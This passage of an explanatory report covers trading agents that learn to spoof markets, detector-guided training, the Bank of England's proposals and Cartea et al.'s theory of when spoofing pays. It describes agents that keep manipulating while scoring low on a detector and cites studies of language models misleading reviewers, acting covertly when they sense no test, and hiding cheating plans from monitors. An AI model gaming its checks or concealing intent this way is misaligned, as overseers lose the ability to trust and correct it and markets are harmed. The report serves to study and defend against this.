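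With the detector's guidance, the average score fell by at least 90%. The guided agents still earned around 40 times as much as the honest policy and about a third as much as the unconstrained learner. That fraction somewhat overstates how much profit the method preserves, since the unconstrained learner earned almost twice as much with smaller bids. The unconstrained learner also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when its fake bids filled by accident. Neither guided agent had such losses, and he concludes that both made good profits without learning to spoof.

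### How large a penalty is enough?

Suppose an agent has to choose between the honest policy, which earned $517 at a score of zero, and the fixed spoofing policy, which had a mean score of 0.842. Under reward shaping, a spoofing profit of *r* counts as 0.158*r*. Spoofing still pays if

$$r > \frac{517}{1 - 0.842} \approx 3{,}272$$

or about 6.3 times the honest profit. The spoofing policy earned $48,627, about 94 times the honest profit. Even after the penalty, this counts as $7,683, almost 15 times the honest reward. The score would have to exceed 0.989 before honest trading became the better choice.

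The calculation is only illustrative because it uses a mean score, while the shaped reward depends on the score at the moment the agent sells at a profit. The agent's last 20 actions may then include the purchase, the bids and the sale, so the detector's confidence may be much higher than average.

Still, the sums suggest why the shaped learner changed its behaviour. On the same rough basis, the unconstrained learner's strategy is worth about $15,100 after the penalty ($61,764 × 0.245), and the shaped learner's about $18,500 ($19,987 × 0.928). The shaped learner found a third strategy that earned about $20,000 and scored low on the detector, so it did not have to give up spoofing for the honest policy's $517 a day. If the honest policy had been the only alternative, a penalty of this size might have failed.

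### Less manipulation, or less resemblance?

The other traders' losses raise doubts about what this third strategy was. Each of the slower order-book traders lost about $84,000 a day with reranking and $86,000 with shaping, against $1,654 when the honest policy was in the market. All ten order-book traders, including the fastest, together lost about $768,000 a day with reranking, compared with $7.0 million with the unconstrained learner and $13,000 with the honest policy. The detector's guidance removed almost nine-tenths of these losses, but the remainder was about 60 times the honest level.

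The guided agents look less impressive when compared with the fixed spoofing policy. The reranked learner's score was about a twentieth of that policy's, but it earned 45% as much, and the order-book traders lost 53% as much as they did under the fixed policy. If the score measured manipulation well, the learner's profit and the traders' losses should have fallen about as sharply as the score did.

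Most of the reranked learner's profit must have come from conduct that the detector rated as almost entirely honest. A low average could conceal occasional spoofing of the old kind, but an agent that followed the spoofing policy 5% of the time and the honest policy otherwise would have earned about $3,000 a day, compared with the reranked learner's $21,871.

The guided learners, which could place, move and cancel bids below the market, earned about 50 times as much as the restricted learner, which could not place such bids and earned $405. Their extra profit therefore depended on bids waiting in the book, which order-book traders use to predict the price.

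A patient buyer can save a few cents a share by bidding a little below the market and waiting for a seller. The guided learners may have used these bids legitimately in this way, while the order-book traders overreacted to real demand. If the catastrophic losses came from fake bids, their disappearance also suggests a genuine change. But savings of a few cents a share seem too small to explain a forty-fold increase in profit. The guidance more likely removed the most recognisable form of spoofing and left part of its effect on the price. The EU's definition looks at effects, so a low score would be a weak defence if the bids still misled other traders.

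Byrd's results can't settle the question, because he judged the training by scores from the same detector that guided it. He defines spoofing in this work as a high score from that detector, and he warns that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". A developer could learn more by scoring the trained agent with a second detector, built from a different spoofer and not used in training. The developer could also repeat the agent's purchases and sales in the simulator without its waiting bids. If the price no longer rose before the sales, the bids had been moving it.

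### More detectors

Byrd's answer to the problem is an ensemble, a set of detectors for different kinds of unwanted behaviour. Market simulations could help developers build the detectors by showing how other traders react to each kind. Developers could then, for example, use the highest score from any detector in the reward formula, so that an agent would have to avoid every pattern in the set. But false alarms would add up. Ten detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of honest sequences would together flag almost 10%, if their errors were independent.

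An ensemble also covers only the patterns people thought to include, and later experiments produced several that a spoofing detector would miss. One is the strategy described earlier, which the learning agent found in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* In the main setting, ten separate purchases of one unit push the price up about eight times as far as a single sale of ten units pushes it down. All of the agent's trades go through, so it leaves no cancelled orders to detect. The researchers call for careful reward design and regulatory safeguards.

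An agent can also manipulate a price without placing misleading orders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning agent a second output, a number between −1 and 1. The software turned this number into words such as "extremely negative" and had a language model write a social media post about the stock in that mood. Another program traded on the mood of such posts. The learning agent's only reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what its second output did.

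The agent learned to set the mood with its posts so that the other program's trades helped its own. Averaged over nine securities, its profit rose from about $533 to $803 a day once its posts reached the other program, whose losses grew by 14% on average. The result needs some caution because profits varied widely from run to run, profit fell on two of the nine securities, and Byrd tested the agent on the same hours it had trained on. The program reading the posts also never learned to discount them. But a detector that reads only orders and cancellations would still have had no access to the posts. Byrd proposes training such agents to avoid harmful posts but leaves this for future work.

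Several agents can also divide a spoof between them. One could place and cancel the large bids while another bought and sold the shares, so neither agent's record would contain the whole pattern. Warlick found that deep Q-networks that shared information about their trades could stay profitable while making detection require far more computation. An exchange that doesn't know which connections belong together would have to test combinations of them. With 1,000 connections, there are 499,500 pairs and more than eight trillion groups of five. A firm that trains its own agents has an easier task because it can merge their records before running the detector. Byrd's method keeps a separate history for each agent, so a firm would have to change the method to merge them.

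A spoofing program can also learn to evade a detector, so Wang and colleagues trained their detector to counter the evasion.

### Labels from real markets

A detector for use outside a simulator needs examples from real trading, and confirmed spoofs are scarce. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks (2024)* uses weak supervision, or training on approximate labels. According to the paper, the stages of a spoof need not follow one another directly, and many other order book updates can hide them. A detector like Byrd's avoids part of this problem by reading one trader's actions at a time. But if a trader mixed in enough harmless orders, the purchase and the sale might no longer fall within the same 20-action window.

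*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks (2025)* takes the spoofer's point of view and relies less on resemblance to known cases. The researchers compare the order book just after a new order arrives with the same book without that order, then use a model of price movements to estimate how the order would affect a spoofer's costs. A spoofer need not place the genuine order they want filled at the same time as the fake one, so the researchers cannot observe it directly and assume a genuine order of $100. They report frequent layering, in which a trader places many fake orders at different prices. They do not try to detect spoofing in one asset for profit in another, because it is very hard to find without data showing which orders come from the same trader.

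This approach might be useful in an ensemble with Byrd's detector. It could flag an unfamiliar sequence if the order would help a spoofer, while Byrd's detector might flag a familiar sequence regardless of its effect on the price. The estimate still can't show whether the trader meant to cancel the order.

### Limits that need no detector

Some rules are easier to enforce because software can check them against a number. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained an agent to sell a large holding across several markets while keeping trading costs low. They used constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward within fixed limits. Their agent could not take more than a set share of the market's volume (for example, 10%), sell too far below the best bid, or trade with itself.

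During training, the agent lost reward whenever it proposed an order outside these limits. A filter called a shield also corrected the order before it reached the market. If the agent tried to sell 1,500 shares while the market was trading 10,000, a 10% limit would cut the order to 1,000. The system also produces cryptographic proofs that a firm could use to show an auditor, without revealing its trades, that it had kept to the limits.

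Borjigin and He tested their agent in a simulator based on ABIDES and report no violations and lower trading costs than with standard schedules. There were no violations largely because the shield blocks them all. One of the three limits, the ban on trading with oneself, could not be broken in the main task because the agent only sells. None of the limits identifies spoofing, because a bid of permitted size at a permitted price passes whether or not the trader means to cancel it.

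A limit on order size could still reduce the damage. With bids of 750 shares, Byrd's unconstrained learner earned $23,644, close to what the reranked learner earned. The ten order-book traders together lost about $1.0 million a day, compared with $768,000 under reranking and $5.0 million when the unconstrained learner bid for 1,500 shares. A plain cap thus achieved much of what the detector did without any labelled examples, and a firm could use both. The right cap would differ between markets and would also restrict honest traders with large orders.

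Research on learning agents for market making often has other aims. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning (2025)* adds a penalty for inventory risk, the danger of holding too many shares when the price moves, and finds that such penalties help improve profit while limiting the risk. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making (2026)* adds a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, but still uses realised profit as the reward. The agent with the penalty earned more than the one without it.

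Firms have a commercial reason to adopt penalties that raise their profits, but less reason to adopt a spoofing detector, which cost Byrd's learner about two-thirds of its profit. A competitor that left the detector out would keep that money. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require an ensemble of detectors as evidence that a firm had tried in good faith to prevent accidental manipulation.

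## The Bank of England proposal to train trading agents on human preferences and the rule book

A spoofing detector discourages only conduct that resembles its training examples. People could give a trading program broader guidance by comparing whole stretches of its trading, or by training it on the rules that bind the firm. Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, considered both. He gave this speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024 as an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He had started out as a trader in the 1990s. (The lawyer Joe Hall, quoted earlier, is a different person.)

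The proposal came from inside the Bank but is not Bank policy. Hall said the views were his own and called the speech an extended thought experiment about programs that firms might build one day, "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM in which machine learning was common among firms that trade with their own money, but they mostly used simple statistical methods to predict prices from the order book, recent trends and volatility. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future.

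### Val and Flo

Hall imagines two neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. "Val" looks for differences between an asset's market price and its fair value, the price that would reflect all available information. "Flo" tries to predict what other traders are about to do. If a share worth $22 trades at $20, Val buys it. Flo may sell it, pushing the price further from fair value, because it predicts that a large fund will sell too.

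A firm would first train Val on past prices and economic data until Val could predict how the market responds to news. The firm would then add limits on risk and losses, and its managers could adjust Val's behaviour through human feedback.

Val could harm the market without manipulating it. If it outperformed human traders for years, investors would move their money to programs like it, and the market might come to depend on similar programs that borrow heavily and react alike. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998. He also recalls an experiment in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a neural network confidently labelled it a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in prices, either accidental or made by a manipulator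 to deceive Val, could turn its signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

Flo is more likely to become one. Hall points out that fast trading programs already read the order book for signs of coming orders, or place small orders to see how others respond. Some trade against a large institution at first, then quickly switch to trading in the same direction. If Flo learned among other learning programs, it might also learn to collude with them, and Hall cites a simulation study on this danger. His more distinctive worry is that Flo would have a reason to make sudden shifts in supply and demand larger or more frequent, because it would profit from them, while Val would lose.

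An invented example shows how it could learn this. Bad news has just pushed a share from $100 to $97. Flo borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at an average of $96.50. The price falls to $96, which triggers other traders' stop-loss orders (instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level). Their selling takes the price to $93. Flo buys the shares back at an average of $94, returns them and makes $2,500 before costs. On a calm day, the same sale would find plenty of buyers, trigger no stop-loss orders and lose a little money. If Flo's inputs include recent price changes, trial and error will teach it to sell heavily after a shock and trade normally otherwise. A firm that tested it only on calm days would see no problem, which is why Hall warns that the incentive might stay hidden until a shock.

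Amplifying a shock is not always manipulation, since traders may lawfully sell a falling share because they expect it to fall further. Selling to trigger other people's stop-loss orders is much harder to defend, and under an effects-based definition a firm could be found to have manipulated the market if the resulting price was artificial. Hall notes that human traders have the same incentive and that the FCA deals with it through the rules on market abuse. He asks whether Flo could learn those rules.

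### How a program learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a program when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Hall compares it to a game of "warmer/colder". For a trading program, it would work as follows.

1. The program produces two records of trading, A and B, under similar market conditions.
2. A reviewer chooses the better one. Reviewers repeat this for many pairs.
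3. The firm trains a second network, the reward model, to give each record a score, *r*, that predicts these choices.
4. The program trains by trial and error, with the reward model's scores in place of, or in addition to, profit.
5. Reviewers compare records of the program's new behaviour, and the firm updates the reward model.

The third step usually relies on this formula for the probability that a reviewer prefers A:

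$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If both records have the same score, a reviewer has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring record to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible.

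The method saves people a lot of time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human comparisons. Nobody had to define a backflip, and the reward model scored every attempt that no person watched.

Hall warns that training on human preferences produces "a reward function that is unknown", so nobody can read it as a rule. A firm knows which records its reviewers preferred but not which features of those records the network learned to reward. Hall suggests the technique mainly as a way for managers to adjust Val to their preferences, and managers may prefer whichever record made more money. Whether the technique limits manipulation depends on who compares the records and what they can see.

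### Reviewers who cannot see the cancellations

Suppose, in an invented example, that a firm shows its reviewers a price chart, the completed trades and the profit, but leaves out cancelled orders. In record A, the program follows the five steps of the spoof described earlier, buys 200 shares at 100.04 and sells them at 100.08. In record B, it buys 200 shares at 100.04, waits without placing any large bids, and sells at 100.05. The spoof earns eight dollars and the honest trade two. The reviewers prefer the spoofing record 60% of the time. Turning the formula around gives the difference in scores:

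$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The reward model now gives spoofing a 0.41-point advantage, although no reviewer approved of spoofing or knew that it had happened. Collecting more comparisons would only make the firm more certain of this misleading score, because the standard error of the 60% figure falls from about five percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000.

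A mild preference among reviewers can also produce a strong tendency in the program. Trained on the scores alone, with no restraint, the program would learn to spoof every time, because it seeks the highest score and does not copy the 60–40 split. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the program's earlier behaviour. The best policy under that penalty chooses behaviour *x* with probability

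$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the probability before training and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the program used to spoof 1% of the time. With β at 1, that rises to only 1.5%. With β at 0.1, the odds of spoofing increase by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the program spoofs 37% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to show reviewers the cancelled orders. If reviewers with the full record preferred the spoof only 5% of the time, the difference in scores would be ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. The firm would not need to show full records in every comparison. If a share *q* of comparisons used them, the overall preference for the spoof would be 0.60(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q*, which falls below half once *q* exceeds about 18%. The reward model would also have to receive the cancellations, because without them it could not distinguish a spoof from an honest trade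 with the same profit.

Real records are harder to review because a fast program can send thousands of messages in the time it takes a person to read one. Reviewers have to rely on software that summarises the messages, and they will miss whatever the summary leaves out. To catch a scheme like the benchmark manipulation described earlier, reviewers would also need to know about the firm's other positions.

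Tests on language models suggest that this problem can occur in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues trained models with a standard form of this method, then asked people to judge the models' answers within three to ten minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. The judges could have found these errors with more time, but more time would not help reviewers find the spoof in a trading record that leaves out cancellations.

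In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A trading firm could similarly weaken a reward that discourages manipulation by adding its managers' ratings to it.

### Training on the rule book

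For Flo, Hall turns to a method that starts from written principles. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022), calling the list of principles a constitution. In the first stage, a language model answered a request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, much as they would use human choices.

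Hall reports Anthropic's claim that the method reduced harmful behaviour and improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. He suggests that regulators or trading venues could require Flo's constitution to include their rule book, but doubts that they need to, because regulators already hold managers responsible for their algorithms' conduct, and managers "should already be implicitly using the rule book in training". He expects each firm to adapt the rules to its own models and thinks market-wide discussion could help establish good practice.

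Hall presents this as an alternative to human feedback, but in the part of training that relies on comparisons, it mainly changes who compares the records and leaves the formula the same. An AI judge could read both records in full, including every cancellation, along with a rule against orders that give false signals about demand. If it chose the honest record 90% of the time, the spoofing record would score about 2.2 points lower. It could also judge far more records than people can.

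Hall does not explain how a training method for chat assistants would be applied to a trading program. Anthropic's model could read its constitution because it was a language model. A network like Flo takes in prices and orders as numbers and cannot read a rule book, so another model would have to read the rules and score Flo's behaviour against them. Flo would then learn from the scores alone. Byrd's detector is similar, but it relies on labelled examples of spoofing instead of written rules. The scoring model might recognise a scheme that nobody had labelled, but Flo could still learn to earn good scores without obeying the rules.

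The judge would also face the legal difficulty of telling a false signal from a real offer. It would have to consider the program's other orders and the firm's positions, and a regulator might still disagree with its answer.

Hall also leaves open how much weight the rules should have against profit. Suppose the firm adds a fixed number of dollars to the program's profit for each point of the judge's score. In the example above, spoofing earns six dollars more than honest trading and scores 2.2 points less, so each point must be worth more than about $2.73 for honest trading to come out ahead. If the program trades a thousand times as many shares and earns $6,000 more by spoofing, each point must be worth more than about $2,730. A weight that works for small trades can therefore be too low for large ones. Byrd's reward formula avoids this problem by taking away a share of the profit, so the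 penalty grows with the profit.

### Hall's conditions

Hall wants managers to update an algorithm's training whenever they find a gap between what regulators intended and what the algorithm does. This depends on someone noticing the gap. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Such reports could help other firms find similar gaps if the FCA shared what it learned from them.

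Managers must also keep reinforcing the rules because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what they learned earlier. The risk is particularly high in trading because firms retrain their programs as markets change. If each update rewards only recent profit, a program may gradually stop following the rules without anyone intending it.

Even a small amount of narrow training can change a model's conduct well beyond the subject of that training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. The result gives firms good reason to retest a program's compliance after every update, even one that seems unrelated to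 the rules, although the experiment did not involve trading and the effect is not quite forgetting.

Hall's next condition is adversarial stress testing, in which testers search for the situations most likely to make the program misbehave. A neural network may not respond smoothly to changes in its inputs, so Flo could trade sensibly when prices fall by 2% or 4% but misbehave when they fall by 3%. Hall wants the tests to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks, as well as making the usual checks of performance and solvency. He recommends simulated markets with several learning agents, and he wants firms to keep testing after release, partly because other agents can influence what a program learns. The simulation would need both a shock and traders with stop-loss orders for the profitable strategy in the earlier Flo example to exist.

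Finally, tests should establish whether the algorithm values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". Suppose spoofing gains eight dollars and detection brings a penalty of 100 dollars. A program that weighs only the gain against the expected penalty will spoof if it estimates the chance of detection at 5%, because the expected penalty is five dollars, but not if it estimates the chance at 20%, because the expected penalty is then 20 dollars. A program that had learned to avoid spoofing regardless of the penalty would not spoof in either case. Since both programs would comply when detection seemed likely, a tester could vary the apparent chance of detection and see whether a program's trading changed.

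Schoen and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained models to read and reason about written rules against deceiving people or acting covertly. In tests unlike the training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for Hall's idea, since the improvement carried over to situations that the training had not included.

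The same study shows why Hall's last condition is so hard to meet. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Unlike these language models, a network like Flo does not write out its reasoning, so a tester would have to infer from its orders alone whether it could tell a simulation from the real market.

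Penalising a model for visible signs of bad intent can teach it to hide them. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning its plans. A firm that penalises a trading program whenever an alert goes off takes a similar risk, which is another reason to keep one detector out of training.

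Besides training, Hall wants limits on risk and losses, constant monitoring by managers, and a kill switch. A manager who chooses a complex model is responsible for the difference between what it does and what a simplified explanation of it predicted. David Milliken of Reuters reported that Hall also said algorithms should follow the spirit of regulation as well as its letter.

He also mentions a less dangerous approach, which he understood to be current practice. A firm can use deep learning to find signals that predict prices, then trade on them with a simpler, more predictable algorithm. If people write the rules for placing and cancelling orders, the program is much less likely to discover spoofing. The firm loses some flexibility, but the program may not need a constitution because it cannot choose its own tactics.

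Hall did not name a firm that trained a trading agent on human preferences or on the rule book. His remark about managers using the rule book "implicitly" describes what they should do and is not evidence that they do it. The secrecy Wellman described to the Senate applies here too, because firms hope to profit from their training methods. The evidence that either method works therefore comes from language models, and the experiments above give more support to written rules than to ratings by people who see only part of the record.

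### From a thought experiment to official concern

In October 2025, Hall told MPs on the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. According to Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall said that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise the matter first with the firms involved and then with regulators.

In the spring, Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*, reported that the Bank and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, had warned that firms were deploying AI in trading. The term covers much simpler systems than Val or Flo, so the warning does not mean that any firm was running an agent like them. That same month, the Bank rejected the Treasury Committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's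 *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter in which Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on herding. This takes up part of Hall's call for stress tests. But a herding test checks whether many programs would sell at once, and could miss a single program that had learned to make the others sell.

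Breeden returned to the subject in June 2026 at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal, discussing in *Agents of change* how AI agents are changing markets and payments (Breeden, 2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports her view that people probably cannot check everything an agent does. This has long been true of fast trading algorithms. If people cannot approve each order, more depends on what the program learned beforehand and on the limits placed on it.

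Hall gave another speech on 11 November 2026, at a workshop on quantitative finance. The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists it as *Principals and Agents*, economists' term for the problem of getting someone who acts on another's behalf to serve that person's interests. The next day, Jakubowski (2026) summarised Hall's warning in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Autonomous trading agents, Hall warned, could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, the supply of standing offers to buy and sell. Collusion and amplification were already the main dangers in the story of Flo. The clearest change is that liquidity provision is more prominent. In 2024, Hall had mentioned it chiefly as something that suffered when simulated traders colluded.

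By then others shared Hall's concern. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC examined in its November assessment what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who had worked on the legal draft about the benchmark experiment, warned on 16 November that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. Training on a rule book would have to make models legally precise, but according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, Barr also said that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable".

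## A test for whether a market-making algorithm will learn to spoof

Hall's stress tests examine a program that a firm has already trained. Before training, a firm could also check whether manipulation is the most profitable strategy in the market where the program will trade. If it is, a program that learns well will probably find it. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used a simple model of a market maker to derive the conditions under which manipulation is most profitable, and checked them against data from the Nasdaq exchange. They worked out the best strategy mathematically rather than studying one particular algorithm, so their results apply to any algorithm that learns that strategy.

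### The market maker's choices

The market maker wants to earn the spread, the difference between the best bid and the best ask, without holding many shares whose price might move. It hands its decisions to an algorithm that acts at fixed intervals, such as once a second. The algorithm knows its inventory, *q*, which is negative if it has sold borrowed shares. It also knows the imbalance of the order book:

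$$\omega = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a}$$

V_b and V_a are the numbers of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. The book is buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3, which means that more than twice as many shares are waiting at the bid as at the ask. It is sell-heavy if ω is below −1/3, and neutral in between.

At each step, the algorithm can buy or sell one share immediately with a market order, place a one-share or large limit order at the best bid or ask, or do nothing. Limit orders expire before the next step. As in Byrd's experiment, no single action is a spoof, so the researchers count a spoof when the algorithm places a large order on one side and then, at the next step, an order on the other side.

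The best strategy maximises

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(Y_t-\lambda\,q_{t+1}^2\right)\right]$$

Here Y is the change in the market maker's wealth, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. The number λ (α in the paper) sets the penalty on inventory. The formula squares the inventory, so the penalty for holding four shares is 16 times the penalty for holding one. A low λ means the market maker tolerates inventory risk well.

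Spoofing can pay because the imbalance affects how quickly orders fill. Using Nasdaq data for six stocks from April 2023, the researchers estimated the chance that a one-share order at the back of the queue would fill within a second:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, buy | 5.01% | 2.11% | 1.61% |
| Intel, sell | 1.58% | 2.22% | 5.61% |
| Apple, buy | 21.96% | 14.99% | 11.80% |
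| Apple, sell | 10.48% | 12.86% | 19.10% |

Other traders' reactions to the imbalance explain these differences. For Intel stock, market orders to buy arrived about ten times as often when the order book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy.

### Selling two Intel shares

Suppose the market maker holds two Intel shares, wants to hold none, and faces a neutral book. The queues averaged about 3,400 shares at the bid and 3,500 at the ask.

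1. The algorithm places a buy order for 3,700 shares at the best bid, which makes the book buy-heavy. There is a 2.11% chance that it buys an unwanted third share. (The model lets at most one share of a large order fill.)
2. Other traders react after a short delay and add bids of their own. The large order expires, but in the model their reaction keeps the book buy-heavy at the next step.
3. The algorithm offers one share at the best ask. The chance of a sale within the second is now 5.61%, where it would have been about 2.5% without the large order.
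4. If the share does not sell, the algorithm offers it again. An Intel book that is buy-heavy in one second is still buy-heavy in the next about 70% of the time.

Byrd's spoofer made money by raising the price. Here the large order leaves the midpoint between bid and ask unchanged and only helps the real order fill sooner. The published estimates are enough to compare this plan with two honest ones over three seconds:

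| Plan | Expected fall in inventory, shares | Expected trading result, cents | Inventory penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a share every second | 0.073 | 0.037 | 11.6λ |
| Large buy order, then offer a share in each of the next two seconds | 0.081 | 0.062 | 11.8λ |
| Sell a share immediately, then offer the other | 1.051 | −0.477 | 2.9λ |

The spoof sells slightly more inventory than patient honest offers and earns about 70% more from the spread, but it risks holding a third share for a while. It is the best of the three plans when λ is 0.01 cents, but at 0.1 cents the penalty is so heavy that selling immediately is best. Unlike this example, the model compares all the actions and counts rewards indefinitely.

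### When spoofing is the best strategy

Let pᵃ be the chance that a sell order at the ask fills and pᵇ the chance that a buy order at the bid fills, with S, N and B for sell-heavy, neutral and buy-heavy books. The theorem first requires that imbalance affects these chances in the expected direction:

$$p^a_S<p^a_N<p^a_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^b_S>p^b_N>p^b_B$$

It also requires that selling is easier than buying in a buy-heavy book, and harder in a sell-heavy one:

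$$p^b_B<p^a_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^a_S<p^b_S$$

If all this holds and a large order always tilts the book, some values of λ make spoofing the best strategy for a market maker that holds shares in a sell-heavy book. The same is true of one that owes shares in a buy-heavy book. In a neutral book, the theorem predicts spoofing on one side only. It predicts that a market maker holding shares will spoof if

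$$p^b_N-p^a_N>\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\left(p^b_S-p^a_B\right)$$

and otherwise that one owing shares will. For Intel, with γ at 0.95, the left side is −0.11 percentage points and the right side −0.29, so the market maker in the example is one that would spoof.

Cartea and colleagues checked whether the conditions held for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. The basic conditions held in all 18 combinations of stock and interval. A further condition, needed for the prediction about neutral books, held in 17.

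The assumption that a large order always tilts the order book is doubtful. A later version of the model, in García Arenas's Oxford thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), lets the order fail with probability κ. The order must still make the intended imbalance more likely, and each of the other two less likely, than they would be without it. The 2023 paper had already explored this as an extension. The highest κ at which the theorem still held was between 0.2 and 0.5 for most of the stocks. For Cisco and Intel it was between 0.04 and 0.2, so a large order would have to work at least 80% of the time, and in some cases 96%.

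The thesis also makes the further condition part of the main theorem and tightens it. The chance of selling in a buy-heavy book must be close to the chance of buying in a sell-heavy one. If selling is the easier of the two, this means

$$p^a_B-p^b_S<\left(p^b_S-\max\{p^a_N,p^b_N\}\right)\min\left\{\frac{p_{N|B}-\kappa/2}{p_{B|B}-\kappa/2},\ \frac{p_{N|N}-\kappa/2}{p_{B|N}-\kappa/2}\right\}$$

where p with a bar is the chance of moving from the imbalance on its right to the one on its left when nobody places a large order. A mirror-image formula covers the opposite case. On the 2023 estimates, the tighter condition holds in at most 15 of the 18 cases. It fails for Apple at half a second and for Microsoft at one second and half a second. This does not clear those markets, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Spoofing can be the best strategy even where they fail.

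### Tolerance of inventory risk

The main finding is that a market maker that tolerates more inventory risk will spoof more often. A large order might fill and leave the market maker further from its target inventory, but a low λ penalizes that outcome only lightly. The researchers also prove that spoofing stops once λ is high enough.

Their simulations suggest that the effect is modest at low values of λ. They ran 10,000 simulations of 50 steps, each with two market makers in the same market, one with λ at 0.01 cents and the other at 0.001 cents. Both had learned their strategies separately and started without inventory. For Amazon, with one-second steps, the more tolerant market maker completed an average of 29.6 spoofs and the more cautious one 27.0. For Cisco, each completed about 37. Such high counts are possible because a large order can complete one spoof and begin the next. The two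 market makers affected each other's results, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of λ, but both spoofed despite a tenfold difference in tolerance.

### When the algorithm wants the large order to fill

The model also complicates the legal definition of spoofing. Cartea and colleagues calculated whether a market maker with two shares in a sell-heavy book, at five-second steps, would do better if its large order filled or if it did not. For Amazon's stock, spoofing was the best strategy only at values of λ where the market maker preferred a fill. A fill would let it buy a share at the bid and quickly resell it at the ask, helped by the imbalance its order had created. For Cisco's, it preferred a fill at lower values of λ and no fill at higher ones.

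The American definition of spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order before execution, and a trader who hopes the order will fill does not obviously have that intent. By the time of a talk in February 2024, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) used "manipulation" for the whole pattern and "spoofing" only where the market maker prefers no fill.

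A fair objection is that market makers normally buy at the bid and sell at the ask. García Arenas replies that in the model only one share of a large order can fill, so a one-share order would earn the same immediate profit and the extra size has no purpose except to tilt the book. This holds in the model, but a real order for 3,700 shares can fill completely, and an honest market maker may want that.

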